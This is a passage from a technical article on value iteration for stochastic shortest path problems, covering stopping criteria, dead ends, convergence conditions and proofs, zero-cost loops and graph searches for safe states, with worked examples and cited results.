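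A program that tests all states still never stops, because the rock's value keeps rising. A program that tests only the bank, where the hiker starts, can stop too early, because the bank's value changes by only 0.01 a sweep between the thirteenth sweep and the switch to the detour. With a tolerance of 0.05, the program stops at the thirteenth sweep. It reports a cost of 10.12, when the true cost is 20, and returns careful, whose expected cost is infinite.

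A small change between sweeps reveals little about the remaining error unless one also knows how long the runs last. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* gives a bound, due to Bertsekas, under which the error is at most the largest change that one more sweep would make, multiplied by the expected number of steps to the goal. The number of steps has to cover both an optimal policy and the one that the current values select. In the retry state, where each try succeeds half the time, the value after ten sweeps is about 1.998 and the next sweep would add about 0.00098. Two steps are needed on average, so the bound is about 0.00195, which equals the actual error. For careful, the expected number of steps is infinite because one run in 100 never arrives. The bound is then infinite too, so a change of 0.01 between sweeps does not limit the error.

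*Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2023) reports that even the most used tools for checking probabilistic systems could return arbitrarily wrong results, because until recently value iteration had no practical error bound. *Sound Value Iteration* adds that the problem affects practical benchmarks as well as invented examples.

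With a smaller tolerance of 0.001, a change of 0.01 is too large for the program to stop, so it continues past k = 1,000 and returns the detour, which is the right action. But the change per sweep equals careful's failure probability, so no fixed tolerance is small enough for every problem. Ashok and colleagues ran the verification program PRISM with a threshold of 10^-8. If careful failed once in a billion crossings, a program that applied this threshold to the bank alone would stop soon after careful became the preferred action, but the detour would need ten billion sweeps to match it.

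## Under what assumptions is value iteration guaranteed to work?

All the failures so far involve a policy that may never reach the goal. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved that value iteration works in spite of such policies if two conditions hold:

1. At least one policy is proper.
2. Every improper policy has infinite expected cost from at least one state.

With finitely many states and actions, J* is then finite in every state and is the only real-valued solution of the Bellman equation. Infinity can also be a solution, as it is in the retry state. The sweeps converge to J* from any real starting values, including negative values and values that are far too high. Some proper policy is optimal, and the optimal policies are exactly those that attain the minimum in the Bellman equation for J*.

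Eaton and Zadeh had already proved these results for positive costs. The 1991 theorem also allows negative costs and extends to states with infinitely many actions, such as the positions of a throttle. Infinite action sets require a third condition, compactness. If the actions are numbers in a range, the range must be bounded and include its end points. The probabilities must vary continuously with the action, and the cost of a limiting action must not exceed the limit of the costs leading up to it. Together, these requirements ensure that a best action exists at every backup.

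### What each condition rules out

The first condition rules out dead ends, such as the rock in the crossing example. In a finite problem, it holds whenever every state has a path to the goal.

A program can check the condition by searching backwards from the goal. It marks the goal, then repeatedly marks every state with an action that may lead to a marked state, until it finds no more. Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues (2025), in *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes*, note that this takes time proportional to the size of the problem. But Kolobov and colleagues warn that verifying the absence of dead ends can be nontrivial. One obstacle is that the problem can be very large. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are over a billion states to search.

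The second condition rules out policies that avoid the goal forever at a finite total cost, for instance by going round a loop that costs nothing. If every step outside the goal has a positive cost, no such policy exists. The condition can also hold when some steps have negative costs. For example, a loop with steps that cost 3 and −1 adds 2 per round, so going round it forever has infinite cost. For a road map, where moves are not random, the two conditions mean that every place has a route to the destination and every loop has a positive length.

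Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis use a one-state example to show why an infinite action set needs to be compact. The planner chooses a number u greater than 0 and at most 1, incurs a cost of −u, and reaches the goal with probability u. Every policy is proper and has an expected cost of −1. But if the current value is −5, a backup with action u gives −5 + 4u, which approaches −5 as u shrinks, so value iteration stays at −5. Every number up to −1 likewise solves the Bellman equation. Adding u = 0 would make the action set compact but break the second condition, since a planner who always chose 0 would never reach the goal and would incur no cost.

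Bertsekas and Yu describe a worse case, the blackmailer's problem. A blackmailer who demands u each time loses the victim with probability u² per demand, so the expected total is u/u², or 1/u. Demanding 0.1 yields 10 on average, and demanding 0.01 yields 100. Every policy is proper, but no fixed demand is best because a smaller one always yields more.

### How the proof works

Let x be any list of real values, one per state, with 0 at the goal. Let T x be the result of one sweep starting from x. For a policy μ, let T_μ x be the result of a sweep that uses μ's action in every state instead of the minimizing action, so T x is never higher than T_μ x. Both operations preserve order, because raising a starting value cannot lower any result.

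After k sweeps from x with the same policy μ, the value of a state is the expected cost of the first k steps plus the expected value of x at the state reached after them. If μ is proper, the second term tends to 0 as k grows, because the process has almost certainly reached the goal by then. The total therefore tends to J_μ, the cost of μ, for any x.

If x is at least as high as T_μ x in every state, then x is also at least as high as the result of any number of sweeps with μ, because sweeps preserve order. The expected value of x after k steps lies between the lowest and highest entries of x, so the expected cost of the first k steps cannot grow without limit from any state. By the second condition, an improper policy's expected cost would grow without limit from some state, so μ must be proper. Letting k grow then shows that J_μ is at most x.

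At the rock, the inequality is x(d) ≥ 1 + x(d), which no real number satisfies. If staying on the rock cost nothing, the inequality would be x(d) ≥ x(d), which every number satisfies. Improper policies are excluded here because their cost is infinite.

The Bellman equation can therefore have only one real-valued solution. Suppose that x and y both solve it, and let μ and ν be policies that attain the minimum for x and y. Then x = T_μ x and y = T_ν y, so both policies are proper, with x = J_μ and y = J_ν. Since x = T x ≤ T_ν x, applying T_ν repeatedly to x never lowers the values, and they converge to J_ν = y. Hence x ≤ y. The same argument with the roles exchanged gives y ≤ x, so x = y.

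Policy iteration finds a solution to the Bellman equation. It starts from a proper policy μ, which the first condition supplies, computes its cost J_μ, and chooses in each state the action that is best for these values. The new policy ν satisfies T_ν J_μ ≤ J_μ, so it is proper and costs no more than μ from any state. The algorithm then repeats these steps with ν. The costs never rise and there are finitely many policies, so eventually no cost improves, and the costs then solve the equation. With infinitely many actions the algorithm may never end, but Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis use compactness to show that the policies still have a proper limit.

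The last step is to show that ordinary sweeps reach this solution from any start. Let μ be the final policy, and add a surcharge δ to each of its steps. Its cost becomes J_μ plus δ times the expected number of steps. A sweep at the original costs lowers these values, so further sweeps keep lowering them. The values never fall below J_μ, so they must converge to the only solution. Sweeps that start δ below J_μ outside the goal rise to it in the same way. For a large enough δ, any real starting list lies between these two lists, and because sweeps preserve order, it converges to the same limit. In the retry state, where J* is 2 and a run lasts 2 steps on average, the upper list starts at 2 + 2δ, so a δ of at least 499,999 is enough for a starting value of 1,000,000.

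Finally, no plan can do better than μ. The first k steps of any plan, even one that changes its rule at every step, cost at least as much as the value after k sweeps from 0, and these values tend to J_μ as k grows.

### Why the error may not shrink at every sweep

In a discounted problem, every sweep is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two lists of values by at most a fixed factor below 1. Sweeps in an SSP are also contractions, under a suitable measure of distance, if all policies are proper.

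Let w(i) be the greatest expected number of steps to the goal that any policy takes from state i, and let W be the largest of these numbers. Suppose two lists differ at each state j by at most E · w(j). After a backup at i, they differ by at most E times the largest expected w at the next state. That expected value is at most w(i) − 1 because one step has been taken, so the difference at i is at most E · (w(i) − 1) ≤ (1 − 1/W) · E · w(i). Every sweep therefore shrinks the distance by the factor 1 − 1/W. For the retry state, W is 2, so the factor is the 0.5 seen earlier. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* gives another proof, which sorts the states into layers so that every action has some chance of leading to a layer nearer the goal.

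If an improper policy exists, W is infinite and the argument fails. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give an example with one state besides the goal, where going to the goal costs 2 and staying costs 1, so a backup replaces x by min(1 + x, 2). Both conditions hold, since going is proper and staying forever has infinite cost. But a backup raises every value below 1 by exactly 1, so the distance between two such values stays the same. From −1,000, value iteration climbs by 1 per sweep and reaches the correct value of 2 at sweep 1,002, while from +1,000 it takes one sweep. By comparison, the retry state, where the error halves each sweep, comes within 0.001 of its limit after 20 sweeps from −1,000.

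Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis remark that the only essential loss is the guarantee of a geometric rate, where the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per sweep. Federgruen (1979) had shown in *Geometric convergence of value-iteration in multichain Markov decision problems* that undiscounted value iteration converges geometrically whenever it converges. The example fits this result because the slow climb ends after finitely many sweeps, but how many depends on the starting value.

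Starting from the cost of a proper policy avoids the climb. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* proves that sweeps from such a start behave like a contraction over blocks of several steps, and that every policy they select afterwards is also proper. Such a start is easy to find. If any proper policy exists, choosing actions uniformly at random also reaches the goal, because the random choices have some chance of matching the proper policy's for as many steps as it needs. In the example, tossing a coin between going and staying has an expected cost of 3, and one sweep from 3 gives 2.

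Value iteration can be slow even when its update is a contraction. Suppose the goal requires 20 heads in a row, and each tail sends the process back to the beginning. This takes 2,097,150 tosses on average. With a cost of 1 per toss, values that start at 0 rise by at most 1 per sweep, so value iteration needs about two million sweeps for a problem with 20 states. Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues confirm that the number of backups can grow exponentially with the number of states even when there are no choices to make. Bonet's *On the Speed of Convergence of Value Iteration on Stochastic Shortest-Path Problems* (2007) proves that the time is polynomial if the values start at or below J* and the largest J*, divided by the smallest cost of an action, is polynomially bounded. So when values start at zero, value iteration can be this slow only if some expected costs are enormous relative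 to the cost of a single step.

### Dead ends that a planner can avoid

The theorem does not apply to the hiker who can take the safe detour, because the rock still has no path to the goal. Kolobov and colleagues define a class with weaker assumptions that covers such problems, the *stochastic shortest path MDP with avoidable dead ends* (SSPADE). In this class, the start state s is known, at least one policy is proper from s, and every policy that is not proper from s has infinite cost from s.

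Sweeps over all states still diverge in this class, and excluding the states that no policy can reach from s doesn't prevent this. The hiker can reach the rock from the bank by choosing badly, so the rock isn't excluded.

Heuristic search does work. It starts from optimistic values, which are nowhere higher than J*, and backs up only the states that the currently best-looking policy can visit from s. In the detour problem with all values at 0, the hasty crossing looks best at first, so the search backs up both the bank and the rock. The rock's value climbs until the detour looks best, just as it does under full sweeps. The best-looking policy now visits only the bank and the far side, so the search no longer backs up the rock. The bank's value stays at 20, and the program can stop without identifying the rock as a dead end.

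This is reliable only if the starting values are optimistic. If the starting value of a state on the best route is too high, the search may settle on a higher-cost route and never visit that state to correct its value.

Kolobov and colleagues prove that the general scheme finds an optimal policy for every SSPADE problem with ordinary Bellman backups. Two well-known programs of this kind, LAO* and LRTDP, may still run forever because they can keep backing up a dead end whose value has not converged. Kolobov and colleagues report that an easy amendment fixes both. But if the careful action rarely fails, the number of backups can remain large unless the planner gives the rock a high initial value.

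### When a program can stop

A program could use Bertsekas's error bound to decide when to stop, but the bound depends on the expected number of steps to the goal, which requires solving a linear system with one equation per state. *Efficient Bounds in Heuristic Search Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansen and Abdoulahi, 2015) gives a stopping test that adds almost no computation when costs are positive.

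Let c be the smallest cost of any action outside the goal, and let r be the largest rise in value during the last sweep. If r is less than c, the policy μ that the sweep selected is proper. Hansen and Abdoulahi prove this with long-run average costs, but it also follows from the 1991 argument. Let x be the list of values before the sweep. No value rose by more than r, so x + r ≥ T_μ x. If we subtract r from the cost of every step outside the goal, the inequality becomes x ≥ T_μ x for the reduced costs. These costs are still positive because r is less than c, so improper policies still have infinite cost, and μ must be proper by the 1991 argument.

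The test also limits the cost of μ. If V is a state's value after the sweep and N is the expected number of steps from there under μ, Bertsekas's bound gives J_μ ≤ V + (N − 1) · r. Each step costs at least c, so N is at most J_μ/c. Substituting this and solving for J_μ gives

J_μ ≤ (V − r) · c / (c − r)

For the retry state after ten sweeps, V is about 1.99805 and r is about 0.00195, so the bound is exactly 2. If the values started at or below J*, V is a lower bound on J* and the formula gives an upper bound.

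With a simple tolerance, the program stopped too early in the detour problem and returned the careful policy. This test prevents that mistake. The careful policy can lead to the rock, whose value rises by 1 at every sweep, so r equals c and the program has to continue. Once the program selects the detour policy, the bank's value stops changing, r is 0 for the states that policy visits, and both limits are 20.

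A tolerance can also be misleading when the policy is proper. If c = 1 and the value is 100, stopping at r = 0.1 guarantees only that the policy's cost is at most 111. To guarantee an error below 0.1, r must fall to about 0.001.

Hansen and Abdoulahi added the test to LAO* and ran it on four standard problems in which every action costs 1.

| Problem | States | States the best policy visits | Iterations until a policy is provably proper | Iterations until the error is below 10^-6 |
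|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 21,371 | 2,262 | 42 | 64 |
| Mountain car | 250,000 | 82,910 | 49 | 263 |
| Double-armed pendulum | 160,000 | 146,153 | 16 | 54 |
| Elevator | 14,976 | 18 | 217 | 400 |

In the elevator problem, LAO* found a provably proper policy, then for several iterations produced policies it could not prove proper, because the search had reached states with larger changes. A policy that fails the test may still be proper, since r can exceed c for a proper policy.

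This method works best when all actions cost the same. If one action costs 0.01 and all others cost 1, r must fall below 0.01 before the test gives any information. Hansen and Abdoulahi suggest using the smallest cost among the current policy's actions instead. They later extended the bounds to SSPs with any cost structure in *General Error Bounds in Heuristic Search Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, and Hansen (2017) derived limits on Bertsekas's bounds that take little or no extra computation. *Value iteration with stopping criterion* (2026) gives near-optimality bounds for a broad class of stopping tests, but leaves systems with random outcomes to future work.

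*Suboptimality Bounds* derives a different bound by starting the values from above, at the cost of a proper policy. Every later policy costs no more than that, so dividing this starting cost by the smallest cost of a step limits the later policy's expected number of steps. On a grid with 11 squares, starting from random moves, the error bound was 62 after one sweep and 0.44 after twelve. The values lie between about −1.6 and 1, so the early bounds are too loose to be of much use.

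Interval iteration, which is common in verification software, runs value iteration from below and above at once and stops when the two results are close. In the retry state, starting from 0 and 4, the sweeps give 1 and 3, then 1.5 and 2.5, then 1.75 and 2.25. The upper run must start from a finite value that is guaranteed to be no lower than the true one. Křetínský and colleagues construct such a value from the number of states, the largest one-step amount and the smallest transition probability. It can be very high, because it must hold for the worst-case model with those numbers.

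Rounding can invalidate these guarantees. In their work on certificates, Chatterjee and colleagues found that ordinary floating-point arithmetic usually violates the inequalities that prove each list is a bound. Rounding the lower run down and the upper run up keeps the bounds correct but may slow or prevent convergence.

Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues speed up the two-sided method by guessing the value of one state. They solve the rest of the problem with that value fixed, then back up the guessed state once. If the result is higher than the guess, the guess was too low. In the retry state, a guess of 3 gives 2.5, so 3 is too high, and a guess of 1 gives 1.5, so 1 is too low. On 474 benchmark problems that guessing and three earlier methods all solved, guessing was fastest in 86, by a factor of at least 1.27 on average, and speeds differed little on most of the others. For problems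 without choices, guessing provably avoids the exponential number of backups. It is still open whether a similarly quick preparation can achieve this when there are actions to choose from.

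## What goes wrong when never finishing costs nothing?

The classical theorem assumes that any policy that may miss the goal has infinite cost from at least one state. Suppose instead that staying on the rock in the crossing example is free. The expected cost is then 10 for the careful crossing and 1 for the hasty crossing, because a stranded hiker incurs no further cost. Value iteration from 0 finds these costs in one sweep and returns the hasty crossing, which fails 90% of the time. If waiting on the bank were also free, the lowest-cost policy would be never to set out.

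Requiring every step to have a positive cost would prevent this, but zero-cost loops are common in ordinary shortest path problems, so Bertsekas and Yu wanted a theory that allows them.

### One state and two choices

Bertsekas and Yu illustrate the difficulty with a problem that has one state besides the goal. We can picture that state as a bus shelter, where a traveller can wait at cost *a* per step or take a taxi to the goal at cost *b*. A backup replaces the shelter's value *J* with min(*a* + *J*, *b*).

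| a | b | J* | Real solutions | Sweeps from 0 | Sweeps from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 only | climb to 5 | drop to 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | every number up to 5 | stay at 0 | drop to 5 |
| 0 | −5 | −5 | every number up to −5 | drop to −5 | drop to −5 |
| −1 | 5 | −∞ | none | fall for ever | fall for ever |

When waiting costs 1, the classical conditions hold and value iteration converges to 5 from any starting value. When waiting is free, a + J equals J, so a backup changes J only if J is above b. With b = 5, the traveller can achieve a cost of 0 by waiting forever, but value iteration reaches 0 only if it starts there. If it starts at 3, it stays at 3, and if it starts above 5, it drops to 5.

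A negative b could represent a payment on arrival that exceeds the fare. The taxi is then the best choice. If b = −5, value iteration finds the taxi's cost from any starting value at or above −5, but if it starts at −8, it stays there. If waiting earns 1 per step and b = 5, the traveller can lower the total cost without limit, and no real number satisfies J = min(J − 1, 5).

Even the correct values may not identify a good policy. With a = 0, b = −5 and J = −5, waiting and taking the taxi both attain the minimum, yet always waiting costs 0. Policy iteration can therefore alternate between the two choices for ever, because it switches from waiting to the taxi and can then switch back when the two tie.

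### A free dead end

Teichteil-Königsbuch gives an example in which the policy with the lowest expected cost nearly always fails to reach the goal. One action costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.9. Another costs −1, a gain of 1, but leads with probability 0.9 to a dead end where staying costs nothing. With the remaining probability of 0.1, either action leads to an intermediate state. One more step from there costs 1 and reaches the goal or the dead end with equal probability.

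| First action | Probability of success | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| costs 1 | 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.95 | 1 + 0.1 · 1 = 1.1 |
| costs −1 | 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.05 | −1 + 0.1 · 1 = −0.9 |

Expected cost alone selects the policy that succeeds once in 20 runs, because its risky action costs less than the safer one and the dead end costs nothing. The risky action's cost is negative here, but it need not be. If it were 0.5, the risky policy's expected cost would be 0.6, still below the safer policy's 1.1. If both actions cost 1, both policies would have an expected cost of 1.1. If the dead end cost 1 per step, both policies would have infinite expected cost and would tie, as described earlier.

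The Bellman equation for the zero-cost dead end is x = 0 + x, so value iteration never changes the dead end's starting value, z. The computed expected cost is 1.1 + 0.05z for the safer policy and −0.9 + 0.95z for the risky one, and the two are equal when z is about 2.2. Value iteration therefore returns the risky policy if z is 0 and the safer policy if z is 3. Only z = 0 gives the true expected costs, but a higher z adds a penalty for reaching the dead end.

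### The best cost over proper policies

In the shelter with free waiting and a taxi fare of 5, a traveller who doesn't have to arrive can wait forever at a cost of 0, but one who must arrive pays 5. Bertsekas and Yu therefore distinguish J* from Ĵ, the least expected cost over proper policies only. Ĵ is never lower than J*, because J* also covers improper policies.

They assume that at least one proper policy exists and that J* is a real number in every state. These assumptions allow zero-cost loops but exclude both the shelter where waiting earns money and Teichteil-Königsbuch's example, where every policy can reach the dead end.

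The method adds a small positive amount δ to the cost of every step outside the goal. If a policy could circle in some trap at a negative average cost per step, J* would be −∞ there, which the assumption rules out. Every trap therefore has an average cost of at least 0, and adding δ raises it to at least δ, so staying there forever has infinite cost. A proper policy's cost rises only by δ times its expected number of steps to the goal.

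With the surcharge added, the problem satisfies the classical conditions, so its Bellman equation has exactly one real-valued solution and some proper policy is optimal. As δ shrinks to 0, the optimal cost tends to Ĵ. In the shelter example, the optimal cost is 5 + δ, which tends to 5 rather than to J* = 0, because any positive surcharge makes the cost of waiting forever infinite.

If the per-step surcharge δ is too large, it can make the wrong proper policy cheapest. Suppose one route costs 4 and takes 101 steps, while another costs 5 and takes 1 step. With the surcharge, they cost 4 + 101δ and 5 + δ, so the first route is cheaper only when δ is below 0.01. If there are finitely many policies, some positive δ is small enough to give the right answer, but a planner may not know in advance how small it must be.

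Bertsekas and Yu therefore start policy iteration from a proper policy, evaluate each policy with the current surcharge, and reduce the surcharge at each round. Every new policy is proper, and the costs converge to Ĵ. The surcharge also breaks the tie between waiting and taking the taxi in the shelter where b is −5. It raises the taxi policy's value to −5 + δ, so waiting appears to cost −5 + δ, compared with −5 for the taxi.

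With infinitely many actions, policies can approach an improper one even as their costs approach Ĵ. Suppose that at each step the planner chooses a number u from 0 to 1 and incurs a cost of u. With probability √u, the process moves to a state from which the last step earns 1, and otherwise it stays put. A fixed positive u has an expected cost of √u − 1, which is −0.9 for u = 0.01 and −0.99 for u = 0.0001. The expected cost approaches its best value, −1, as u shrinks, but no policy attains it. At u = 0, the process never moves and the cost is 0.

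### Why value iteration works from above

Value iteration also finds Ĵ without a surcharge if every starting value is at least as high as Ĵ. Bertsekas and Yu prove this by placing the sweeps between two limits.

With the surcharge, the optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation with an extra δ on the right-hand side. Letting δ tend to 0 shows that Ĵ satisfies the original equation. A sweep from Ĵ therefore returns Ĵ, and since sweeps preserve order, sweeps that start above Ĵ never produce values below it. Ordinary sweeps also never give higher values than sweeps that follow a proper policy, which converge to that policy's cost. So in the limit, the values cannot exceed the cost of any proper policy. Together, these two bounds leave Ĵ as the only possible limit.

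If the retry state also has a free waiting action, the result of value iteration depends on the starting value. Each backup now replaces J with min(J, 1 + 0.5 · J). Starting from 10, the sweeps give 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, halving the distance to Ĵ = 2 each time. Starting from 1.5, the value never changes, because waiting gives 1.5 and another try gives 1.75. If some proper policy attains Ĵ, convergence from above is always geometric, at the same rate as sweeps that evaluate that policy alone.

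The starting list can be the cost of any proper policy. This can also be much faster than adding a surcharge and starting at 0. In the shelter with a fare of 5 and a surcharge of δ = 0.001, the value starting at 0 rises by only 0.001 per sweep, so it needs about 5,000 sweeps. Starting at 100 with no surcharge, it reaches 5 in one sweep.

In some problems, a planner knows that Ĵ is at most 0 everywhere. Bertsekas and Yu give the example of searching several sites for a valuable object, where each search may cost something but the searcher can stop at any time at no cost. Starting value iteration at zero then means starting at or above Ĵ. After k sweeps from zero, value iteration also gives the least cost any policy can achieve over the first k steps. If J* is real-valued, these two facts imply that J* = Ĵ, so improper policies have no advantage.

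After the program finds Ĵ, we still have to choose a proper policy, because a free loop can also attain the minimum. Guillot and Stauffer keep only the actions that attain the minimum and, in each state, choose one that lies on a path to the goal with the fewest steps. Every state then has a path to the goal under the chosen actions, so the policy is proper and its cost is Ĵ.

### When J* does not satisfy the Bellman equation

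When some costs are positive and others negative, J* may not satisfy the Bellman equation. In an example by Bertsekas and Yu, a fork leads with equal probability to one of two loops. The steps in one loop cost 1, −2 and 1, and those in the other cost −1, 2 and −1.

| Steps taken in the loop | Total in first loop | Total in second loop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
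| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These totals cycle forever without converging. For such cases, Bertsekas and Yu define the cost as the highest level to which the expected running total keeps returning. Each loop has cost 1. The fork has cost 0, because the peaks in one loop coincide with the troughs in the other and keep the expected running total at 0. However, a backup at the fork gives 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 1 = 1. Adding a high-cost exit at every state creates a proper policy without changing J*.

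If the planner could choose a loop at the fork, either choice would cost 1, but choosing by coin toss would cost 0. So random choices can improve J* here, though they never improve Ĵ under Bertsekas and Yu's assumptions.

### Merging free states

If no step has a negative cost, J* always satisfies the Bellman equation. Bertsekas and Yu merge every state where J* is 0 into the goal and can then compute J* from any real starting values.

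A program can find these states without computing the other costs. It lists every state that has a free action, then removes any state where every free action may lead off the list. It repeats the removal until nothing changes. With n states besides the goal and m pairs of a state and an action, this takes at most about m · n steps.

After the merge, every remaining trap contains a step with a positive cost, since otherwise J* would have been 0 at all its states and they would have been merged. Staying in such a trap forever therefore has infinite cost. If J* is finite everywhere, the classical conditions hold and value iteration converges to J*. Without the merge, value iteration must start from 0 wherever J* is 0. The paper also includes a proposition that J* is the only nonnegative real solution, but the shelter with free waiting is a counterexample, since every number from 0 to 5 is a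 solution there.

In the crossing example with a free rock, this procedure merges the rock with the far bank. The result, J*(s) = 1, is correct only because the changed problem counts being stranded as arriving, so the procedure is unsuitable for a planner who needs the hiker to get across.

A different merge keeps the requirement to reach the goal. Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues (2018) explain in *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Weight-Bounded Properties in Markov Decision Processes* that earlier work on nonnegative costs collapsed each free trap into a single state. In the shelter example, this removes the free loop and leaves only the taxi, so the cost is 5.

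This fails when positive and negative costs cancel around a loop. Suppose moving from x to y costs 3, moving back costs −3, and the only exit, from y, costs 10. Reaching the goal then costs 13 from x and 10 from y, so the two states cannot share one value. Baier and colleagues developed a "spider construction" that keeps both states but removes the loop. In this example, it can make x the hub, give x an exit that costs 13, and leave y with one action, which leads to x and costs −3. With this construction they obtained the first polynomial-time algorithm for problems with arbitrary whole-number costs.

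### Policies as flows

Guillot and Stauffer reach similar results by treating a policy as a flow through a network. They record how many times a run is expected to take each action. In every state, the expected number of departures must equal the expected number of arrivals, plus 1 at the start. For the retry state, this gives x = 1 + 0.5 · x, so x is 2. The policy's expected cost is the sum of each action's cost multiplied by its expected count, and minimising this sum subject to these equations is a linear program.

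A transition cycle is a flow that satisfies the same balance conditions but with no flow entering at the start, so it circulates without ever reaching the goal. Guillot and Stauffer prove that every permitted flow is a weighted average of the flows of proper policies, plus a transition cycle. If no transition cycle has a negative cost, removing the cycle cannot raise the flow's cost, and at least one proper policy in the average costs no more than the original flow. Some proper policy is therefore optimal among all plans that reach the goal in a finite expected number of steps.

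A linear program can check for negative transition cycles, so a planner doesn't need to know beforehand that J* is real-valued. If there are no such cycles and every state has a path to the goal, value iteration converges when started from above J*, and so does policy iteration if it changes an action only for a strict improvement. When costs are nonnegative, the same approach generalises Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes.

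Requiring a finite expected number of steps excludes some strange plans. Suppose each round in a trap adds 1 to the total cost or subtracts 1, with equal probability, and the planner can leave for the goal at any time. A planner who waits until the total falls to −1,000, or to any lower target, will succeed with probability 1. Baier and colleagues call such traps "gambling". The total is a symmetric random walk, so the expected wait is infinite, and Guillot and Stauffer's definition of a proper policy therefore excludes this plan.

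### Infinitely many states

For problems with infinitely many states and nonnegative costs, J* is still the smallest nonnegative solution of the Bellman equation, and Bertsekas shows that Ĵ is the largest solution within a suitable class. The simplest version of this result requires that the cost of a step be bounded. It also requires a policy whose expected number of steps to finish stays below one fixed limit from every state where a proper policy exists. The class then consists of the nonnegative solutions that are bounded over those states. Value iteration converges to Ĵ from any bounded starting function at or above Ĵ. Other solutions may lie between J* and Ĵ.

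Outside this class, solutions can be larger than Ĵ. In a version of Bertsekas's example, a process at position x reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves to 2x, always at no cost. The true cost is 0 everywhere, but J(x) = x, for positive x, also satisfies the Bellman equation, since 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 2x = x. Value iteration that starts from J never changes it, even though J is above the true cost and the only policy is proper. This happens because J doubles with each move that misses the goal, which offsets the halving of the chance that the process is still running. Restricting the class to bounded solutions excludes J.

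Merging the states where J* is 0 can also fail in infinite problems. In a finite problem where J* is positive outside the goal and finite wherever Ĵ is finite, Ĵ is at most some fixed multiple of J*, which forces the two to be equal. With infinitely many states, the ratio of Ĵ to J* can be unbounded, so they can differ even when J* is positive everywhere outside the goal.

*Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2015) extends the idea to other problems, including worst-case planning. A policy is regular for a chosen set of starting values if sweeps with that policy converge to its cost from every start in the set. If the best cost over regular policies satisfies the Bellman equation, value iteration converges to it from any start in the set that lies above it, as it does to Ĵ in an SSP.

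## How can dead ends be found before costs are computed?

A planner can find every dead end from the graph of possible moves, which records the states that each action may lead to but not the costs or the sizes of the probabilities. A failure that happens once in a billion attempts counts the same as one that happens nine times in ten, so rare failures don't cause the errors here that they cause in value iteration.

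A program can find the states where P* is 0 by reusing the backward search that checks whether a proper policy exists. The states it leaves unmarked are the dead ends. In the crossing example, the search marks g, then marks s because the careful crossing may lead to g. The rock d stays unmarked because its only action leads back to d.

### Finding the safe states

A marked state may still be risky, as the bank is when there is no detour. To find the safe states, where P* is 1, the program repeats the search on a shrinking set of candidates:

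1. Start with every state as a candidate.
2. Discard every action that may lead outside the candidates.
3. Search backwards from the goal with the remaining actions, and remove every unmarked state from the candidates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a search removes nothing.

Verification researchers call this problem almost-sure reachability. The table shows the procedure on the crossing example, first without and then with the detour that costs 20 and always reaches the goal.

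| Problem | Round | Candidates | Actions left at s | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detour | 1 | s, d, g | careful, hasty | d |
| No detour | 2 | s, g | none | s |
| No detour | 3 | g | – | nothing |
| Detour | 1 | s, d, g | careful, hasty, detour | d |
| Detour | 2 | s, g | detour | nothing |

The program must remove the states where every action risks a dead end, and also those where the actions that avoid dead ends can't lead to the goal. At the state y described earlier, a hiker can wait or jump, and jumping has an even chance of landing on the goal or in a dead end. Waiting never leads to a dead end, so y still has an action in round 2. But waiting doesn't lead to the goal either, so the backward search leaves y unmarked and the program removes it.

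Every state that survives to the end has a path to the goal, and no remaining action can leave the surviving set. A policy that always takes the first action on a shortest path is therefore proper on this set, by Bertsekas and Yu's test. Conversely, no policy is certain to reach the goal from a removed state. Such a policy could never take an action that might lead to a state removed in an earlier round, so it would have to reach the goal with the actions that were left. But then the search would have marked its starting state, and that state would not have been removed.

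Each round except the last removes at least one state, so a problem with n states and m possible transitions takes at most about n · m operations. Large problems often need a symbolic method, which stores sets of states in compact form and processes a whole set in one step. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives a symbolic version that also works backwards from the target and removes states with no path to it. *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives* (Chatterjee, Joglekar and Henzinger, 2011) reduced the number of symbolic steps from order n² to order n · √m. Its method covers the more general task of visiting some set of states infinitely often, which includes reaching a goal where the process then stays.

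The verification program PRISM runs both kinds of search before it computes any maximum probability. Its routine Prob0A finds the states where every policy fails, and Prob1E finds those where some policy is certain to succeed. PRISM's methods for Markov decision processes build on work Bianco and de Alfaro published in 1995.

### Value iteration on the safe states

After the program removes the unsafe states and the actions that may lead to them, a proper policy exists. If every step outside the goal also has a positive cost, both classical conditions hold, and value iteration converges from any real starting values.

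The removal doesn't change J* at the safe states. J* is finite only where P* is 1, so an action that may lead to an unsafe state has infinite expected cost and cannot attain the minimum at a safe state. In the problem with the detour, the detour is the only action left at the bank, and the first sweep gives the correct value of 20. Without the removal, value iteration took about a thousand sweeps to reject the careful crossing.

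If waiting on the rock costs nothing, the search still removes the rock, because it ignores costs. The sweeps then give 20, the least cost of a crossing that is certain to succeed, whereas value iteration on the full problem would give 1. The search does not remove zero-cost loops among the safe states, so these still require one of the remedies from the previous section, such as starting from above.

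In 2012, Kolobov and colleagues wrote that detecting diverging costs was "an unsolved problem, to our knowledge". Detecting them is difficult from the values of successive sweeps alone. But in a finite problem with known probabilities and positive costs, the diverging states are exactly the unsafe ones, and algorithms for finding those were already available. Value iteration lists all the states anyway, so adding a graph search is practical. It is less practical for heuristic search, whose main advantage is that it avoids listing all the states.

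### The equation for P*

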